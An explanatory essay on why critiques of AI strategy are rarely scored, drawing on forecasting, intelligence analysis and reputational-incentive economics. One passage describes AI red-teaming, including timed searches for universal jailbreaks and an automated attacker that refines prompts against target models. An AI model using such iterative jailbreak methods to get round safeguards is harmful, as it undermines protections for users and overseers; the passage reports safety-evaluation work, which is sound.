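# Incentives of Critics and Planners When Strategy Critiques Are Never Scored

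## What would it mean to score a critique of a strategy?

Governments, AI companies, research groups and individual writers publish plans for handling advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Some plans would slow development by treaty, and others rely on earlier AI systems to help make later ones safe. Every prominent plan draws critics, who argue that it will fail or that a different plan would do better. Both planners and critics make claims about the future, and people rarely compare those claims with what happened. Much of what is known about people whose claims are rarely checked comes from outside AI, especially from intelligence agencies, which have had this problem for decades.

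A plan is a proposed course of action and an explanation of why it would reach its goal. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI safety community (the researchers and advocates who work to prevent AI disasters), describes a plan its author held in 2024. The community would buy time through voluntary company commitments and agreed red lines, use AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful to do useful research, and turn that research into technical and policy solutions. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near term, but that there might be enough political will for commitments to pause once the danger became plain.

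A planner is a person or organisation that writes, owns or defends a plan. A strategy critique is a claim, with reasons, that a plan will fail or is worse than another. Outcome feedback is later information on whether a claim was right, available to the people who judge the claimant. It has to reach those people because information that only the critic sees, or that arrives after her audience has stopped paying attention, does not affect her standing.

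Scoring means comparing a recorded claim with the outcome by a rule fixed in advance. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes how US intelligence agencies graded the workmanship of their reports (the sourcing, the logic, the handling of uncertainty) and held post-mortems on obvious failures, but never systematically checked how often their estimates were right. Good workmanship probably helps accuracy, but an analyst can argue carefully and still be wrong. The essay on the 2024 plan is a looser check than scoring. Its author chose to look back and concluded that many of the governance plans had failed, which is outcome feedback, but no rule from 2024 defined failure.

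### The Brier score

The best-known rule for scoring probabilities is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over claims, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, she scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it does not happen, she scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, which is sixteen times as high.

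Squaring the error gives her a reason to be honest. Suppose she believes 80% but considers sounding more confident. By her own estimate, saying 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty has a worse expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and a more cautious 60% also comes to 0.20. In general, someone who believes p and states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

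The first term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill, so scores on different subjects are hard to compare. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody can beat an average of 0.25 on fair coin tosses, while a person forecasting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace can average about 0.07 with no more skill. (They print 0.077, which is the probability itself, one in 13.) Similarly, a critic who only attacks hopeless plans would get excellent scores.

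A single score is also weak evidence of skill. The forecaster who scored 0.64 may have been right to say 80%, since events with a 20% chance do occur. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell skill from lucky guessing. The project took nine months to gather enough answers to identify its superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Judging skill therefore requires a track record of all of a person's scored claims, including the misses. A long record also shows calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. But calibrated forecasts can still be useless. A weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten,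 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### Testing a model and criticising a plan

Red-teaming, which in AI now usually means attacking a model to find its faults, is a kind of criticism that gets plenty of feedback. The term comes from military and cybersecurity work, where, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), it covered problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from Prussian war games through Cold War simulations to a US Army programme at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own plans. It complains that AI companies have narrowed red-teaming to testing things already built. The paper doesn't say so, but part of the reason may be that people who attack a model find out whether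 the attack worked, while people who attack a plan mostly don't.

A tester who types a prompt meant to extract forbidden help learns within minutes whether the model complies or refuses, and can then try again. Software can run the same loop. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI's internal system GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target model, uses the response to adjust its next attempt, and drops the attacks that fail.

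The results of individual jailbreak attempts can be combined into measurements. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. It timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. For requests about biological misuse, the second model took about 40 times as much expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Although the search now takes longer, each attempt still succeeds or fails quickly. The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not check whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

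Strategy has no such feedback loop. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, finds that audiences take his views on strategy too seriously. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he argues that experiments often correct a researcher, whereas someone with a bad view of the strategic picture may never meet enough evidence to change it. This fits what Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposed views of expert intuition, agreed on in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). They concluded that the worth of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Nobody has had that chance with international pauses on AI, because there has been no series of them from which to learn which ones hold.

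When critiques of a strategy have no scores, people may be tempted to rely on scores from other work instead. *Playing in the dark* warns AI safety researchers that when the real state of play is hidden, whatever does show a score draws their attention, and that apparent success on such measures is weak evidence of skill. A researcher's good record at breaking models may be some evidence of their judgment about treaties, but probably not much.

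### Five reasons why no score arrives

Suppose a planner proposes that the leading AI states agree to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and a critic answers, "this plan fails because rival states will not honour a pause". This is an ordinary objection to such a plan and may well be true, but several things can keep anyone from ever finding out.

The first difficulty is that the states may never adopt the plan. The critic made a claim about how governments would behave under a pause, and without a pause there is no behaviour to observe. Some plans are useful to their planners even if no government adopts them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, a detailed proposal for managing AI, recalls in *Introducing Plan A* that one purpose of releasing it was to give readers a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. A critique that ranks two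 plans is even harder to score, because the world can try at most one of them under the same conditions, and nobody can observe how the other would have turned out.

Even if the states adopt the pause, the warning can change the outcome. Say the critic puts 80% on cheating, the planner responds by adding inspections of data centres, and the rivals comply. She receives a Brier penalty of 0.64, even though her warning may have been the most useful sentence anyone wrote about the plan. Alternatively, officials in each capital might read that the other side will cheat and decide to cheat first. The critic would then get credit for predicting a collapse she helped cause.

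Scoring a critique can also take a long time. If a critic claims that a pause will break down, the pause might hold for fifteen years and fail in the sixteenth, and the claim stays open until then. By that time, the people who hired, cited or ignored the critic will have made up their minds about her on other grounds. Some strategies can be judged sooner, though. *Have we already lost?* found a good deal to judge after only two years.

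The critique's wording also makes it hard to score. The critic did not say which states are rivals, whether one small secret training run would break the pause, or whether the plan would have "failed" if cheating began only after ten years. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a real-world example of the same problem. If an analyst writes that Syria's president will probably lose power "soon" and he goes into exile two years later, reasonable people can disagree about whether she was right. Writing "by 31 December 2015" instead would have prevented that disagreement.

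Forecasters can be vague for honest reasons. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), they report feeling that strict clarity stops them from saying what they mean, and that numbers suggest a precision they do not have. But vagueness can make forecasts less accurate as well as harder to score. *Value of Precision* found that converting numerical probabilities into common verbal categories consistently reduced predictive accuracy, even with the terms recommended to intelligence analysts.

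Lastly, even a clear claim with a near deadline goes unscored if nobody is responsible for checking it. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis across the US intelligence agencies from 2005 to 2008, said that no mechanism existed to evaluate their collective performance. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) found that many people in those agencies resisted measurement and were more comfortable with critical review, in which experts discuss the faults of past work. They warn that in other complex fields, experts who rely only on such reviews often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

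A common excuse for not scoring is that it would take too much work. One official reckoned that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean reviewing at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up if each graded one judgment a day.

### What cannot be scored and what merely goes unscored

If no pause ever takes place, nobody can find out how the rivals would have behaved under one. A critic's claim that a rival government never *meant* to comply may also be impossible to check, even after that government cheats, because, as Friedman and Zeckhauser accept, analysts can rarely verify statements about leaders' preferences and mindsets. Predictions of catastrophe pose a different problem, because if one comes true, there could be nobody left to score it.

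Vague wording and the lack of a checker are obstacles that people choose to leave in place. The critic left out the date, and her publisher and readers did not ask for one. If she rewrote the pause claim with dates and conditions, at least part of it could be scored. A long horizon only delays the score. A warning that changes events is harder to score, because the record has to show what the planner did in response.

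In one collection of 2,897 intelligence forecasts that Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, researchers could score 1,943, about two-thirds. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) extracted 99 forecasts from 41 reports that described likelihoods in words. They had experienced analysts put a number on each forecast so that they could compare the reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Writing about AI strategy is more conditional than most intelligence reporting, so a smaller share could probably be scored, but there is little reason to expect that share to be near zero.

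Scores reconstructed afterwards are open to dispute. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market had been more accurate than the reports, but Mandel (2019) contested this in *Too soon to tell*. The analysts had given their own forecasts on each question before estimating the probabilities implied by the reports, so their own opinions could have influenced those estimates. A critic who writes down her probability at the start avoids this problem, because nobody has to infer it later.

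A more basic objection is that every AI plan is unique, so results from one are no evidence about the next. Intelligence scholars have raised the same point about their own questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that scoring is meant to test the forecaster, not to recover the true odds of a single event. If the same question came up repeatedly, anyone could estimate the odds from past results, and nobody would need a forecaster's judgment.

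### What critics gain instead

Critics who are not scored on accuracy can still be rewarded for other things, such as persuasion. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe analysts who have reason to overstate the odds of strategic threats, because a bigger number gets a policymaker's attention. The policymaker may learn to discount such warnings, but without scores he cannot know by how much. Similarly, the critic of the pause may find "will not honour" more persuasive than "might not".

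Another reward is standing as a contrarian. Intelligence agencies value dissent in principle, but because nobody measured whether the dissenters were right, it was hard to tell a considered unorthodox view from opposition for its own sake. Dissent could also count against an analyst, since one who kept questioning basic assumptions close to a deadline could wear out her managers. The third reward is for loyalty. Subjective appraisal encouraged analysts to write what pleased their superiors, and a critic whose employer or political allies already oppose a pause has a similar incentive. Planners face the same pressures, since a confident plan attracts support and colleagues expect its owner to stand by it.

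A critic's incentives don't settle whether rival states would honour a pause. She may like an audience, enjoy standing alone and work for an opponent of the treaty, yet still believe what she wrote and be right about how those governments would act. Her incentives are a reason not to take her claim on her word alone, but her arguments still need an answer.

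## What does an adviser say when no one can check the answer?

Economists have shown that an adviser who wants to be known for good judgment has every reason to report her findings only under fairly narrow conditions. These conditions are hardest to meet when nobody will learn whether she was right. In most of their models, the adviser has no stake in the decision and no favourite plan, and only wants her audience to think she is well informed.

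The standard model comes from *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). Cheap talk is the economists' term for statements that take no money or effort to make. In the model, an expert privately receives a signal, which is evidence about an unknown fact, and sends a report to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the fact, compares it with the report and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert does not know her own ability, and she chooses the report that she expects to make the evaluator think best of her.

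### A worked example

Suppose officials ask an adviser whether rival states would cheat on an agreed pause in AI training. The answer is either A, they would cheat, or B, they would comply. Everyone initially gives A a 65% chance. Half of all advisers are good and half are poor. A good adviser's evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time, and a poor adviser's does so 50% of the time. The adviser's reputation is the probability the officials give to her being good, so it starts at 0.5.

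Her evidence points to B. Since she may be good or poor, she should treat it as 70% reliable. The chance that B is true and her evidence points to B is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. The chance that A is true and her evidence wrongly points to B is 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195. She should therefore give B a probability of 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.195), or about 56%.

If the officials will see the outcome and expect honest reports, a correct report raises her reputation to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. Her expected reputation is 0.56 × 0.64 + 0.44 × 0.17 ≈ 0.43 if she says B and 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.17 ≈ 0.38 if she says A, so she does better by reporting her evidence. An adviser whose evidence points to A has an even stronger reason to report it.

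If the officials will never see the outcome, perhaps because no government adopts the pause, they can judge her only by her report. A good adviser would receive evidence for A with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the officials take reports at face value, saying A gives her a reputation of 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.5) = 0.55, while saying B gives her 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.5) = 0.43, so she says A whatever her evidence shows. Saying A helps her reputation because the officials think A is likely, and so expect well-informed people to say A more often than people who are guessing.

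But once they realise that every adviser says A, they can't keep taking reports at face value. They learn nothing from a report of A, so her reputation stays at 0.5. Partial honesty isn't stable either. If advisers said B even slightly more often when their evidence pointed to B, B reports would come disproportionately from poor advisers. Saying B would still hurt an adviser's reputation, so advisers would stop saying it. The only stable result is that reports carry no information.

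Saying B earned the adviser 0.43 with or without feedback. Feedback made honesty the better choice only by lowering the value of falsely saying A from 0.55 to 0.38. If she is unsure whether the officials will ever see the outcome, honesty is her best choice only when she thinks there is at least about a 69% chance that they will. With a more evenly divided audience, which gave A 55%, a chance of about 21% would be enough.

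### When feedback is not enough

If the officials start out 80% sure of A, an adviser whose evidence points to B will say A even when the officials will see the outcome. Her evidence raises her own probability of B only to 37%. If the officials take her report at face value, she expects a reputation of 0.47 from saying A and 0.34 from saying B, as the table shows.

| Officials' starting belief in A | Will they see the outcome? | Reputation from saying B | Reputation from saying A |
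|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Yes | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 65% | No | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 80% | No | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Ottaviani and Sørensen give the general condition for honest advice. They measure an expert's ability, t, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), so her evidence is correct with probability (1 + t)/2. If the average ability is Et, honesty is possible when the prior probability of A is between (1 − Et)/2 and (1 + Et)/2. In the example, good advisers have t = 0.8 and poor ones have t = 0, so Et is 0.4 and the range is 30% to 70%. Outside that range, the prior outweighs an average expert's evidence.

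The adviser who says A at 80% isn't lying in one sense, since she does think A is more likely, but the officials lose her evidence, which should have brought them down from 80% to 63%. That could matter a good deal if they were deciding how much to spend on inspections. Asking her for a number instead of a yes or no doesn't help, because officials who hear "63%" can work out that her evidence pointed to B, and they think less of her ability as a result. Under a Brier score, where lower is better, she would by her own estimate expect about 0.23 for stating 63% and about 0.31 for stating the 90% she would have believed with evidence for A. So a rule fixed in advance can reward an honest report that a sensible audience, judging her ability as best it can, would punish. This works only if she cares about the score itself. Ottaviani and Sørensen likewise note that explicit payments could restore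 honesty, though they leave payments out of most of their analysis.

With only two possible signals, honesty can remain an equilibrium after a small change in the numbers. But real evidence comes in degrees, and they prove that full honesty is almost never an equilibrium when signals lie on a continuous scale. In several of their examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme report looks like the product of bad information. An expert might still credibly convey that a quantity is above or below the usual estimate, but not by how much. A rational audience allows for the shading and isn't systematically misled, but it learns less than the expert knew, and the expert gains nothing on average either.

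Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the two-signal model in a laboratory experiment with 94 people. Reporters drew balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the two colours were unrelated. Reporters saw the shell, and evaluators then used the report and the core to judge which urn the ball came from. Reporters earned more when evaluators thought the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were blue.

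The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but reporters' behavior matched the theory only loosely. They misreported about half the time at 60%, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. Honesty could not have been an equilibrium at 80%, but about three in ten reporters were mostly truthful under both conditions, perhaps because they disliked lying. Evaluators always saw the core, so the experiment tests how well feedback works and doesn't show what happens without it. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Marco Ottaviani, who co-wrote the study, advises firms to trust experts more when the answer is very uncertain and less when it already seems clear.

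### Slanting reports towards the audience

Newspapers and broadcasters face the same problem as the adviser. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models an outlet that wants its customers to think it is accurate. Its only goal is to win their business, and they want only the truth. High-quality outlets know the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets have imperfect evidence, know that they are ordinary, and can report whatever they like.

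Without feedback, an ordinary outlet protects itself by matching the pattern of reports customers expect from a high-quality one. If customers think A is 65% likely, a high-quality outlet will report A 65% of the time. An ordinary outlet whose evidence is right 70% of the time would report A only 56% of the time if it were honest. It makes up the difference by reporting about one in five of its B findings as A. The slant grows as customers become surer of A. Some information still gets through, unlike in the adviser's case, because the high-quality outlets stay honest.

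The slant shrinks as customers become more likely to learn the truth, and above a certain probability it vanishes. Competition can have the same effect, because a rival protecting its own reputation has reason to expose a false story. Adding outlets under one owner does not help if they share a reputation, since each will confirm what the others said. By the same reasoning, ten critics who depend on one institute's reputation may provide no more of a check than one critic would.

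Gentzkow and Shapiro find that when audiences disagree, as they often do, outlets may divide the market, each slanting its reports towards its own customers. An outlet with equal numbers of customers on both sides reports honestly, because any slant that pleases one half displeases the other half just as much.

Their evidence on feedback comes from fields where outcomes are soon known. Weather forecasters' stated chances of rain are well calibrated. The *New York Times* sports editors' American football picks from 1994 to 2000 could be checked within days, and they favoured one New York team slightly and the other less than average. Stock analysts are more over-optimistic about companies with volatile earnings, where a slanted forecast is harder to detect. These findings fit the theory, but weather and football differ from foreign wars or tax policy in many ways besides feedback.

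In a study of 58 American markets, local television stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally before the 2000 election when they had more competitors. Each additional station with local news was associated with a fall in imbalance of about a third of a standard deviation. This is a correlation, and equal speaking time isn't the same as accuracy.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that people slant their reports to seem honest. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), senders paid for being perceived as truthful sent more false messages, and they fitted the falsehoods to the receiver's political party. Unpaid senders on average did not tailor their messages this way. The economist Canice Prendergast's theory of "yes men", in which workers tell managers what they already think, uses similar reasoning.

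### Control over whether anyone checks

So far the speaker could not influence whether the truth comes out, but speakers often can. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2014), in *Media silence, feedback power and reputation*, consider a newspaper with uncertain evidence of a corruption scandal. If it publishes the story, a trial may follow that shows whether the newspaper was right. If it prints something safe instead, readers never find out that there was a story. To exclude slant, the paper assumes that readers think a scandal and no scandal equally likely.

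An ordinary newspaper in this model suppresses some of its evidence, and it suppresses more when published stories are more likely to be checked. More feedback makes reporting worse here because only published stories get checked. A newspaper with a better reputation also suppresses more, since it has more to lose from a mistake and can keep its reputation by staying silent. An ordinary newspaper never publishes a scandal if three-quarters of newspapers are high quality, its own evidence is right 60% of the time, and every published scandal gets checked.

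Checks that happen whether or not the newspaper publishes have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all newspapers are high quality and a published scandal has a 50% chance of being resolved. If an unpublished scandal has a 10% chance of coming out anyway, an ordinary newspaper always publishes only if its evidence is right at least 75% of the time. If that chance rises to 30%, the threshold falls to 57%.

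Critics and planners also have some control over whether anyone can check their claims. A critic can avoid being checked in 2030 by writing that a pause is "unsustainable" instead of writing that it "will fail by 2030". A body that reviewed every prominent critique, including those that give no date, would reduce the advantage of being vague. Scoring only critics who volunteered precise forecasts could increase that advantage, because the vaguest critics would keep their reputations intact.

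The content of the advice can also determine whether it is tested. If officials follow a planner's advice to act, everyone sees how the plan turns out, but a plan they drop on a critic's advice is never tried. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models advisers who hold back from recommending risky actions because visible failures damage their reputation for ability. Such an adviser might reject a good plan while being honest about every fact in it. Inaction can also fail visibly, though, and an adviser who warned against acting before a disaster might damage her reputation just as much.

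### When disagreement pays

Many critics of AI plans seem to enjoy contradicting their audiences, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which advisers say what people expect. Economists call following prevailing opinion herding and contradicting it anti-herding. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change which of the two it predicts.

One such change is to let experts know how good they are. Suppose the officials are 80% sure of A and will see the outcome. A good adviser who knows her ability and has evidence for B gives B a 69% chance and wants to say so. A poor adviser knows she is guessing and would rather say A. But if only good advisers said B, saying B would prove that an adviser was good, so poor advisers would copy them. In equilibrium, good advisers say B 26% of the time and poor ones about 19%. When advisers did not know their ability, nobody could credibly say B. Now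 contradicting the audience is a weak sign of skill, because much of it is bluffing by poor advisers.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find a similar temptation when experts who know their own ability report a best estimate on a continuous scale. Better experts hold more extreme views on average, so an expert can try to look better by exaggerating. They add that a rational audience would expect this, so the exaggeration may not persist in equilibrium.

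Competition for standing can have a similar effect. In *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001), two experts speak in turn, and an expert is worth most if she is the only smart one. The second expert always opposes the first if being the only smart one is valuable enough, and otherwise she may follow. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) finds that decision makers with careers to protect contradict public information and other people's advice too often. Some avoid asking for advice even when it is free. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), found that decision makers contradict advisers too often even without a contest for a job or a wage.

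Some kinds of rivalry don't produce contrarians. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that caring about relative reputation changes nothing if experts' errors are independent and each expert's payoff depends in a standard way on everyone's true ability. Their proof assumes that the outcome always becomes known, and it doesn't cover contests in which the top-rated expert takes everything.

In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) drop the assumption that the audience always learns the outcome, and they let one expert start with a better reputation than the other. Suppose an audience thinks one critic is 80% likely to be perfectly informed and her rival 40% likely, and that a critic who isn't perfectly informed is right 70% of the time. The two speak simultaneously, and the audience expects honesty and never sees the outcome. If they agree, their reputations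 become 84% and 48%. If they disagree, their reputations fall to 66% and 11%, because the audience mostly blames the less trusted critic. The more trusted critic therefore gains from disagreement if she cares about her share of their combined reputation. Her rival's evidence probably points the same way as hers, so her best way to disagree is to contradict her own evidence. She reports honestly again when the audience is likely enough to learn the outcome.

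Evidence from real forecasters is mixed. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* found significant anti-herding in an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants were told about the consensus. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, well-regarded decision makers herd less because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a bad outcome. The newspaper that goes quiet to protect its good name does roughly the reverse, but it can escape judgment by saying nothing, while a manager has to make a decision.

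In another model, from *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), experts are honest even though the truth never comes out. A judge has to choose between an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing. The judge knows enough to rule out some answers. If only one claim is consistent with what she knows, she picks that speaker. If both are, she picks the speaker with the more extreme claim. Moderate claims are more likely to seem plausible, but this rule cancels their advantage, so the quack gains nothing by making one and the expert can tell the truth. If she chose at random when both claims were consistent, the incentive to please her would return. Preferring the bolder speaker is therefore not always a mistake, though here it depends on the judge knowing something about the subject and on exactly one of the two speakers being an expert.

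### Which assumptions fit critics of AI strategy

The lack of feedback fits strategy critiques best. Few critics of a proposed treaty can expect even a 21% chance, let alone a 69% chance, that their audience will see how it would have gone. The audience's dependence on its own beliefs also fits. When officials or donors can't judge a claim by its outcome, an obvious alternative is to judge it by how plausible it sounds to them.

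Other assumptions fit less well. These models give the audience a single starting belief, but people who follow AI strategy disagree widely, and many critics write mainly for those who already share their outlook, which is closer to Gentzkow and Shapiro's divided market. Such a critic can seem brave to outsiders while telling her own readers what they expect. Critics also tend to read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors are not independent. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, highly correlated information leads to more herding.

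Critics probably don't know their own ability, since events seldom test their strategic judgments. An overconfident critic may contradict her audience as readily as one with good reason to be confident. If so, the audience learns less from her boldness than it would in the model.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that a report doesn't change the facts or what the evaluator will see, but a strategy critique may change both. Their expert doesn't care what anyone decides, whereas most critics of AI plans want a particular plan to be adopted or rejected. A critic who thinks a bad treaty would be a disaster may say so to a hostile audience even if it hurts her reputation. The same concern can lead her to overstate her case.

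Finally, the equilibrium results assume that the audience understands the speaker's incentives and discounts what she says to match. The evaluators in the experiment by Meloso and colleagues failed to do this, even after many rounds in which they always saw the answer. In the condition where reporters misreported more, evaluators should have given less weight to whether a report had matched the outcome, but they gave it more. People who judge strategy critiques rarely see the answer, so they have even less chance to learn how much to discount what they hear.

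## Does confidence win over accuracy without feedback?

The advisers in the economists' models choose what to say, but real advisers also choose how sure to sound. An official who hears that rival states "will certainly cheat" may take the certainty as a sign that the speaker is likely to be right. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic, and it is sensible when people who sound sure are usually right. But it also lets an adviser who knows very little gain influence just by sounding sure, unless her listeners can find out how often she is wrong.

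Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much the effect of an adviser's confidence depends on whether listeners can find out how accurate the adviser is. They invented advisers and set each one's confidence and accuracy separately, because confident people are often somewhat more accurate and someone who follows a confident adviser could be responding to either.

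### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues asked participants to guess people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their probability over 14 ten-pound intervals between 90 and 230 pounds. An adviser then named one interval and said how confident she was in it, and participants could revise their answers. The researchers told them that the adviser had better information because she had seen a full-body picture. More accurate participants earned more lottery tickets for $100 prizes, under a scoring rule closely related to the Brier score.

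Each participant had the same adviser throughout. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the right interval for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four intervals every time.

To measure persuasion, Sah and colleagues reduced each spread of probabilities to a single best guess and calculated

persuasion = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |adviser's answer − first guess|

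If a participant first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165, the result is 15/20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 usually means that she adopted it. (The formula ignores direction, so moving away from the advice also counts as persuasion.)

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 on persuasion and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no reliable difference. The second study divided 377 people into three groups. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, people in another could buy it, and the third group got none.

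| Feedback | Confident advisers | Unconfident advisers | Accurate advisers | Inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

Sah and colleagues found that confident advisers were much more persuasive when there was no feedback, while accuracy made no difference. With free feedback, accuracy did affect persuasion, and the small advantage for confident advisers could easily have been chance. They analysed the three groups separately, so the differences within each group are better established than the contrast between groups.

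The participants without feedback had good reason to think that the adviser knew more than they did, and they had little besides her stated confidence to judge her by, so relying on it wasn't foolish. The experiment is more informative about the adviser's incentives. When nobody could check her advice, she gained influence by sounding sure, and nothing suggested that she gained less if she was always wrong.

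In the third group, feedback on the next photograph cost one lottery ticket, when a photograph could earn at most two. People with a confident adviser bought feedback 0.63 times on average out of a possible five, compared with 1.58 times for people with an unconfident one. Those who never bought any were much more persuaded by confident advisers (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence made no difference to those who did (0.67 against 0.68). People chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with. Still, this condition is probably the closest to the position of someone reading a strategy critique. Readers can often find a critic's old claims if they spend an afternoon looking, and a confident tone may make them less likely to look.

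Participants rated the accurate, confident adviser's credibility at 4.41 out of 5 when they had free feedback and 3.54 when they had none, but they followed her advice about equally closely in both cases. If officials behave similarly, asking them which critics they trust would understate how much a confident critic influences them.

### The penalty for confident error

When feedback was free, overconfidence reduced advisers' credibility. In the second study, advisers who were confident and wrong received a credibility rating of 2.39, compared with 2.98 for those who were unsure and wrong. Accurate advisers who sounded unsure were rated only slightly lower than accurate advisers who sounded confident (4.27 against 4.41), although the first study found a somewhat larger gap. So an adviser who expects her listeners to learn the answer has good reason to be cautious when she might be wrong.

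*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) had already found this penalty in experiments on testimony. The Psychologist describes a case in which participants heard two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) concludes that people assume confidence is justified until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead.

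Listeners could check the witnesses' mistake, which was unrelated to the accident, and they used it to judge testimony they couldn't check. Readers of strategy critiques could do the same. A critic who is certain that a treaty will collapse may also make claims about existing laws or last year's spending on computer chips, which readers can look up. If she is confident but wrong about those, readers have some reason to doubt her certainty about the treaty. But a critic who gets such details right may still have poor judgment about governments, and one who leaves them out gives readers nothing to check.

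People can prefer a mildly overconfident adviser even when they see how each forecast turned out. Sah and colleagues discuss a 2004 experiment by Price and Stone, who named the confidence heuristic. Participants saw two advisers' forecasts for 24 stocks, along with what happened to each stock. Both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times, but one stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Participants preferred the more confident adviser. She looked more accurate on most individual forecasts, and to notice her overconfidence, participants would have had to compare her stated probabilities with her success rate over the whole series.

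### Competition among advisers

Competition can reduce slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news, but Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, found that it increased overconfidence. In their experiments, advisers tried to sell their advice, either competing with other sellers or paired with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they exaggerated more when they had competitors. Competition had the same effect in a further experiment where advisers varied in quality.

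The difference may come from how rivals can respond. A competing newspaper can investigate a false story and print the truth, but a rival adviser who suspects overconfidence may only be able to sound surer herself. Critics of AI plans can do some of both. They can publish rebuttals, but they have no facts that would settle whether a treaty would hold in ten years.

Some of this overconfidence is sincere, because people generally overestimate how accurate their judgments are. But Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point to research suggesting that advisers also exaggerate knowingly, because they expect to benefit or think that admitting uncertainty will hurt them. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (Elfenbein, 2009) reposts a press report in which Don Moore, a co-author of both the weight-guessing and the advice-selling experiments, discussed scientists who lose out to more emphatic activists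 and lobbyists. When asked what a responsible adviser should do if honest advice risks being ignored, he said he was not sure he had a great answer.

### Telling good advisers from bad without the answers

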